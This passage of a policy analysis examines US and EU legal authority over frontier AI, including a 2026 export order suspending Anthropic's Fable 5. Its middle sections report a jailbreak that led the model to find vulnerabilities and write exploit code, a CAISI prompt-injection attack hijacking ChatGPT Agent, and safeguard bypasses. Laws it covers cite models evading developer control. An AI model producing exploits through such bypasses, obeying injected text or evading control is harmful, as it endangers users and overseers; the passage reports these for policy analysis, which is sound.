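Republican politicians and industry groups had argued that the Act was meant to increase production, not to restrict a technology. The Institute thought this argument legally dubious, and Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of national defence. But the Institute found the reporting requirement unusual, because earlier surveys were one-off and Biden's order required reports indefinitely. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

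If a developer's tests showed that its model could help someone grow a virus, the company had to report this to Commerce, but section 705 gives the department no power to block the model's release. Title I of the Act lets the president decide who gets scarce materials and services. In theory, the government could allocate chips only to developers that met safety requirements, or order the others to prioritize different work. The Institute considered this unlikely because no president has used the power to allocate supplies since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used a related power over contracts to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, not to restrain an industry.

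Most of the Act, including section 705, expires unless Congress renews it. Congress missed the September 30, 2025, deadline, and the powers lapsed until a new law in November extended them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that the annual defence authorization act then extended them to September 2026. A House bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would add five years.

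The administration was still treating the Defense Production Act as in force in October 2026, when it announced $150 million of spending under the Act to increase petrol and diesel production (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). Congress may have extended the Act along with government funding, which runs to December 11. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists several other authorizations that need action around the same date. An AI reporting system based on section 705 could therefore lapse if Congress failed to pass a budget on time.

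Section 708, which does not expire, protects companies from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements approved by the president. The Institute suggests that AI laboratories could use it to share information about dangerous capabilities or agree on how fast to increase the size of their training runs. The president cannot force a laboratory to join such an agreement.

### Emergency powers and cloud computing

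The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. IEEPA is the legal basis for most US economic sanctions.

Biden's 2023 order used IEEPA to monitor foreign companies that rent American computing power. It relied on the emergency President Obama had declared over foreign hacking in 2015, so Biden did not need to declare a new one. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any deal that could let one of them train a powerful model usable for hacking. A provider would have to tell Commerce if a foreign company rented those 25,000 chips for four months, but not if an American company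 trained the same model on them. Commerce does not seem to have adopted the rule.

The Act also bars the president from restricting "informational materials", such as books and films. Nobody has settled whether this exception protects a model's weights. If it does not, the government might be able to make American laboratories pass safety tests before selling subscriptions abroad, a possibility the Institute raised in 2024.

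In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" imports, which the Court held does not include a power to tax. Customer checks and sanctions should survive the ruling, because the Act expressly mentions investigating and prohibiting transactions. But a president who tried to base a licensing system for AI on the word "regulate" would now have a harder case. Three of the six justices in the majority also applied the major questions doctrine, so declaring an emergency does not guarantee that a president can avoid it.

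### How export controls work

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a control list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations, and has used it to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

An export can take place without anything leaving the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without U.S. permanent residence, the regulations treat this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export.

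BIS can also impose a licence requirement without changing the list, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. In the letter, BIS tells the company that certain exports now need a licence because they might end up in, for example, a foreign weapons programme. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. BIS sent one of these letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce keeps these letters private and often follows them with broader public rules.

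Export-control regulations generally do not apply to software that its owner has published for anyone to use. A developer that posts a model's weights online may therefore escape the controls, even though nobody could recall the copies if the model turned out to help with weapons. Closing this gap would raise a First Amendment problem. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, because the rules restrained speech in advance. The Institute thinks weights may have less protection than ordinary source code, since they instruct a computer but no human can read them. Controls on models that a company keeps on its own servers carry less First Amendment risk.

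In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration added model weights to the control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted those with published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, arguing that it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. BIS did not complete the rescission until November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

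### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against this use, and anyone could subscribe to it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

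Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report, and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, later said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's.

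On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days earlier, making government testing of new models voluntary, but the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving any foreign national access, including those in the United States and its own employees. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no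 details of the security problem.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time. A U.S. billing address does not show that a customer is an American citizen, and one company's account may serve employees from several countries. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, although the rule applied only to foreigners. Its older models stayed available.

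Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to trick, so withdrawing models over bypasses like this one would stop nearly all new releases.

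Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and called the order a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety. The administration had some reason to worry, because Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. If one trick could get past the safeguards, a better one might reach abilities that weaker models lack. Anthropic's comparisons show only that this trick did not reach such abilities. But the administration published no tests of its own, so outsiders could not judge how likely a more serious bypass was.

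On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and let the company's own foreign staff use it again. He withdrew the entire licence requirement on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although the filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, Commerce's decision to restrict the model is harder to justify.

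In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities give the military-intelligence concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict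 every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

Another, more basic objection is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send requests over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. In 2016 it explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

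Commerce could answer that access gives away some of the technology, since a rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own system on the replies, a technique known as distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive because, under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States an ordinary program in the form that computers run is not a deemed export, even though an expert could laboriously work back to the source code.

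Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself need a licence. This would justify blocking particular answers, but Lutnick's order covered all of them, including help with a wedding speech. Mayer Brown also points out that Lutnick never identified the controlled items that the models were supposed to help someone develop.

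Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

BIS has since made a similar claim about chips. Its November 2026 rule restricts foreign data centres from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not to the bureau's own staff. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously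 advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority. The rule does not cover models, but if a court upheld it, another order like the one against Anthropic would be easier to defend.

### The GPT-5.6 request and the Pentagon's blacklist

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in late June to only a small set of approved customers, at the government's request (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). The company called this a short-term step and told the government which customers were taking part. Neither Axios nor Mayer Brown mentions any order or statute behind the request. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen a rival lose its two best models on 90 minutes' notice. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the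 advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats the two episodes as a de facto licensing scheme.

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had used a different power against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to get the models without those restrictions. In February 2026 he instead designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally applies to foreign threats. The designation shut the company out of defence work, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop dealing with it.

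Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, MeriTalk reports. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another procurement law. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reported that the designation was still in force on June 15 and warned against assuming that the government would lose in court.

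Procurement law lets the government choose its suppliers, but it gives the Pentagon no authority over how a developer tests its models or who else it sells them to. In this case the Pentagon penalised a company for insisting on restrictions, so the designation did nothing to make AI safer and may discourage other developers from setting limits.

The quarrel also cast doubt on the motives for the June export order. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that each day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Lutnick may have acted purely on security grounds, but he published nothing that would rule out a grudge.

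### Stopping a model without a safety standard

On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested all of them against one standard. They also asked what Anthropic had to do to get its models back and who would decide. A drug company can find out most of this from the FDA before it applies for approval, but Anthropic could not, because export law mainly covers who might receive an item and what they might do with it, and contains no test of whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

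A company that receives such a letter also has few ways to challenge it in court. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires public comment on new rules and lets people challenge arbitrary decisions. The company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it could not win just by proving that the bypass was trivial. Spencer Fane adds that Lutnick's final letter contained no criteria for reimposing the controls and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

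Some of this secrecy and speed is justified. Officials cannot publish a working bypass while the model is on sale, and attackers could use it during a comment period. But Commerce could have given Anthropic its evidence confidentially in writing, then published its reasons once the company had fixed the flaw. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence before the shutdown. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with clear and fair procedures, and bills before Congress would create such a power.

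Export controls would also miss much of the risk of catastrophe. An American citizen in the United States who asks a model how to grow a virus does not receive an export. An AI agent that escapes its operators' control inside an American laboratory may never cross a border. The June order affected American users only because Anthropic could not check nationality. A developer that had already verified every customer's passport could have kept selling both models to Americans, including any who wanted to misuse them.

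In its 2024 memorandum, the Institute for Law & AI did not think existing laws could support a full licensing system for frontier models, but it expected new uses of export controls on AI soon. It also identified "is informed" letters as a way for BIS to act immediately. The Institute's examples mostly concerned publishing a model or transferring it abroad, but Commerce went further and cut off people who were only using one.

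The government can therefore use an old statute to take a frontier model off the market, at least for 18 days and when the developer chooses not to contest it. That is more than most readers of the 2024 memorandum would have expected, but much less than the system the Institute envisioned. No developer has to apply to Commerce before training or releasing a model, and after June 30 no licence requirement applied to Fable 5 either.

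The order fits poorly with the mandate explanation, which predicts that bodies without a mandate over catastrophe will not compel anyone. Commerce had no mandate over AI safety, yet it issued a binding order over a dangerous capability by interpreting its export powers very broadly. Officials who were determined to act did so without a suitable law, but they had to treat a weakness in a model's safeguards as a question about its users' nationality.

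## Public bodies that test and advise without power to order

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models but cannot order a developer to do anything, and neither can its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Both study severe risks, including weapons, with whatever access developers choose to give them. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it used an export-control letter rather than acting through CAISI. During 2026 President Trump added a voluntary review framework, an accord with six companies and a task force.

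| | CAISI and the AI Security Institute | Executive Order 14409 framework | White House Accord | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that agree to cooperate | Developers that opt in | Six companies that signed | Federal agencies |
| Which harm | Mainly hacking and biological or chemical weapons; loss of control too in Britain | Advanced hacking ability | Safety failures generally | AI risks generally |
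| Before or after harm | Before release if the developer allows it, otherwise after | Before release | Both | Advice on both |
| Information it can demand | None | None | None | None from companies |
| What it can order | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, though its members run agencies that can |

### Two testing bodies without a statute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress had already told NIST to study AI and develop voluntary standards for it, so the department needed no new law, and the institute could continue after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security risks. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to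 put the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Until such a bill passes, a commerce secretary can reorganise or close the center.

The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. It hired a director in April 2026, and the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered agencies on September 29 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force'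 for AI Policy* (2026).

British ministers also set up their institute in November 2023, without an Act of Parliament. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It therefore works mostly on risks that older statutes miss, and leaves much of the harm they cover to regulators.

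### What developers hand over

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The British institute relies on similar voluntary arrangements. Developers sometimes let testers use a version with weaker safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed the normal ones.

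The tests measure, for example, whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, or help a beginner with a laboratory procedure. A recent example, DualChem, is a set of 600 chemistry questions that CAISI developed with the company Scale AI. The answers have both harmless and harmful uses, because an attacker rarely needs to say that he wants a weapon. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was potentially dangerous. That is a useful warning about safeguards, but a chemistry exam can't establish whether a novice could make anything.

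Both bodies have published some of their results, including joint reports in late 2024 on pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. A year later the British institute reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. It also reported progress, with experts needing about ten minutes to find a general bypass for biological misuse in one model but more than seven hours in a model released six months later. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

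A developer that refuses access breaks no law. Google told *TIME* in 2025 that it had given the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. Dozens of British politicians accused the company of breaking a pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul, but the institute had no power to penalize it.

A developer's refusal does not always prevent testing. In 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by running the published weights itself, though by then anyone else could run them too. Neither body can do the same with a closed model that a developer uses only inside the company, where a loss of control could start.

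### Two findings that led to changes

OpenAI described a case from each body in September 2025. CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI's engineers had thought the flaws harmless because of other protections. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with text that tricked the agent into following an attacker's instructions, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let the attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

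The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to keep OpenAI's products from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI responded to some of them by changing its software, how it enforced its usage policies, or how it trained the filters that look for dangerous requests.

These accounts come from OpenAI, and a company has little reason to publicise a finding it ignored. Still, a fix within a day is much faster than anything the FTC achieved with Rite Aid.

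### Thirty days under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It told agencies to set up a secret process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get it early.

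The 30 days come before those trusted partners receive the model. They are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The order does not require the developer to wait for the results or fix what the government finds. The test is about hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

Section 3(c) says the section does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from using the framework as a basis for licensing, but it does not ban licensing altogether, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies have by law. Commerce could therefore send Anthropic its export letter ten days later without contradicting the order's text, even though the letter affected Fable 5 much as a refused licence would have.

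The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* says that Trump rejected a stronger draft on May 21 because he worried it would weaken America's advantage in AI. The draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review of models before release and formal authority to evaluate them. Without a statute behind it, the draft might not have survived a court challenge even if he had signed it.

Lawyers doubt that the final framework is entirely optional. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) warns that the government could come to expect every developer to take part in the review window and the trusted-partner tier. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (Mondaq) says that refusing may damage a company's reputation and draw scrutiny on national security grounds. OpenAI seems to have faced those risks when the government asked it to hold back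 GPT-5.6, but the pressure came from Commerce's export powers rather than the order.

### A framework nobody outside could read

The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework. A White House official said they had finished it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on August 4. People expected the framework to resemble the tests already under way.

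The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the tests themselves classified makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn which skills worry the government. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for taking part. As Semafor noted, a small developer that missed the briefing would have had to decide whether to opt in without knowing what it was agreeing to. Outsiders also couldn't check a company's claim that it followed the framework.

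### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. Trump called the accord a "constitution" (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it as law. He told reporters that the companies understood "they have to self-police" (WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026)).

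External audits could be an improvement, depending on who chooses the auditor. The day before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued that safety claims about AI rest on tests by the developers or by vendors they select. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. In early November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises, according to Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*.

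The accord may have a legal consequence its signatories did not intend, because the FTC could treat a company's claim as deceptive if the company advertises its audits and then hires no auditor.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

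The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. It is supposed to cover cybersecurity, biological threats, the water supply, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation.

Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says the force will also examine how agencies learn of AI-related hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and how they could respond better with their existing powers. The force's charter reportedly raises the question of whether laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of such incidents. The force cannot create that duty, but Congress could, or the president could try to use section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as Biden did. Clayton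 has said he will also consider what steps Congress might take.

Trump has not said what powers the force has, and a presidential announcement cannot give it power over private companies. Ferguson can approve a subpoena to a developer, but only as head of the FTC and under its statute. The same is true of the separate task force that the Justice Department launched on November 5 to work with Clayton on fraud, organised crime and foreign threats (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

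Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her worry is reasonable, since the next president could abolish the force as easily as Trump created it. But a review of existing law can be useful even if the reviewers can't enforce anything, provided they publish it and someone acts on it.

### Trust and its price

Voluntary bodies can start work quickly because they need no legislation or rulemaking. They can change a test as soon as models improve, whereas an agency would have to amend a binding rule. They may also get more access, because a developer will hesitate to give an unreleased model to an agency that could fine it for what the tests reveal.

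Developers' trust in a testing body is fragile even when that body cannot punish them. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers in the federal framework may face more probing questions about their training data and internal tests, and that a government store of sensitive model details could attract hackers. Developers may also wonder who else will see their answers, given that the FTC plans to seek information from METR, an outside research group.

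The more serious weakness is that developers control access to their models. A company rushing a dangerous model to market has the strongest reason to refuse testers, or to let them in too late for their findings to matter, while a company with a cautious model and plenty of time loses little by cooperating. Voluntary testing is therefore least effective for the releases that most need it. The Congressional Research Service adds that even if every developer took part, the review might be too short to find the risks.

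The government can undermine the tests too. Officials at CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders will struggle to tell while the center publishes so little. No statute requires it to publish its results or protects its director from dismissal.

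### Whether advice counts against the mandate explanation

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute were testing models for weapons knowledge by 2024, before any agency had a law aimed at that danger. The British institute also stopped working on bias to concentrate on severe risks. The mandate explanation is therefore wrong if it means that public bodies ignored catastrophe because it lay outside their mandates.

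The prediction that bodies without mandates do not compel companies has held up much better. Neither institute has ever ordered a developer to delay a model or repair a safeguard. To ask a company for help, a public body needs a budget, some staff and a general power to do research. NIST had that power from Congress, and British ministers had it without a new Act. Forcing a company to help requires a law that permits it. The testing bodies are therefore consistent with the claim that legal mandates explain who could give orders, which is a smaller claim than that mandates explain who cared about the risk.

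The history of Executive Order 14409 doesn't fit even the smaller claim as well. Trump lacked a statute for mandatory reviews, but he said he dropped them because they might slow American companies down. CAISI published its test results and then stopped, though the law hadn't changed, so its silence also needs another explanation.

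## Laws that give a public body a mandate over catastrophic AI risk

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that imposes binding duties on developers of the most powerful AI models and puts a public body in charge of those duties. By contrast, a developer can legally deny CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute access to its models. All four laws cover AI-enabled weapons and loss of control, but only the EU's lets officials take a model off the market.

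| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Which harm | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | As in California | As in California |
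| Before or after harm | Both; a risk is enough | Disclosure by the time of release, incident reports afterwards | As in California | As in California |
| Information the government can get | Documents, incident reports and access to the model | Safety framework, model reports, quarterly risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Much the same, plus registration; incident reports within 72 hours | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit |
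| What it can order | Changes to safeguards; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Penalties, through a court | Penalties, mostly through a court | Penalties, through a court |
| Responsible office | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | DIGIT, a new state office, receives reports; attorney general sues | Emergency management agency and attorney general receive reports; attorney general sues |
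| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

### Which models and which disasters

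The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The data centre with 25,000 chips that would need 116 days to reach Biden's reporting threshold would reach the EU's in:

10^25 ÷ 10^19 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days

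The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, but may argue that its model is exceptionally harmless for its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it is as capable as the larger ones.

The three state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, regardless of what a model can do. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is exempt from all three, even if it is unusually good at virology. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites forecasts that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might also become dangerous, and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027.

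California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the deaths or injuries in the table, or to the damage. The model must do one of three things:

1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
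3. evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois copied most of this. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. The exclusion is reasonable for a textbook passage, but a model could be dangerous because it picks out the relevant facts from published research on pathogens and corrects a beginner's mistakes. A developer and a prosecutor could easily disagree about whether that help was already available.

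The EU's definition covers risks that come from a model's most advanced abilities, can spread widely and could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of victims. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects developers to address weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

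### Article 55 and the AI Office

Article 55 of the AI Act gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that run it from attack. A developer that publishes its model's weights has the same duties.

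The Act does not specify how good the tests or safeguards have to be. Independent experts filled in some of the detail in a Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and release a model only if its risks are within those limits. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code. Meta must still obey Article 55, but it has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

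The AI Office, which supervises these developers, is part of the Commission and not an independent agency. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to use four powers through it:

- It can demand documents and information under Article 91, and fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers.
- If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself under Article 92.
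- It can require a developer to improve its safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a developer that breaks the rules. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

The Commission can act before anyone is hurt, though developers do not need its approval to release a model. It can also order changes to a model, which no American agency has clear authority to do. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

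### The first formal demands

The Commission used its new powers within four weeks. On August 29, 2026, the AI Office sent two sets of binding requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes these companies' answers as being about safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account is probably right that they mostly concerned copyright.

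The Commission did not name the recipients, but Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing a Euronews report, names OpenAI and Anthropic and says the Commission found their voluntary accounts of the summer's incidents insufficient. In September a Commission spokesman told AI companies that it was high time they got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

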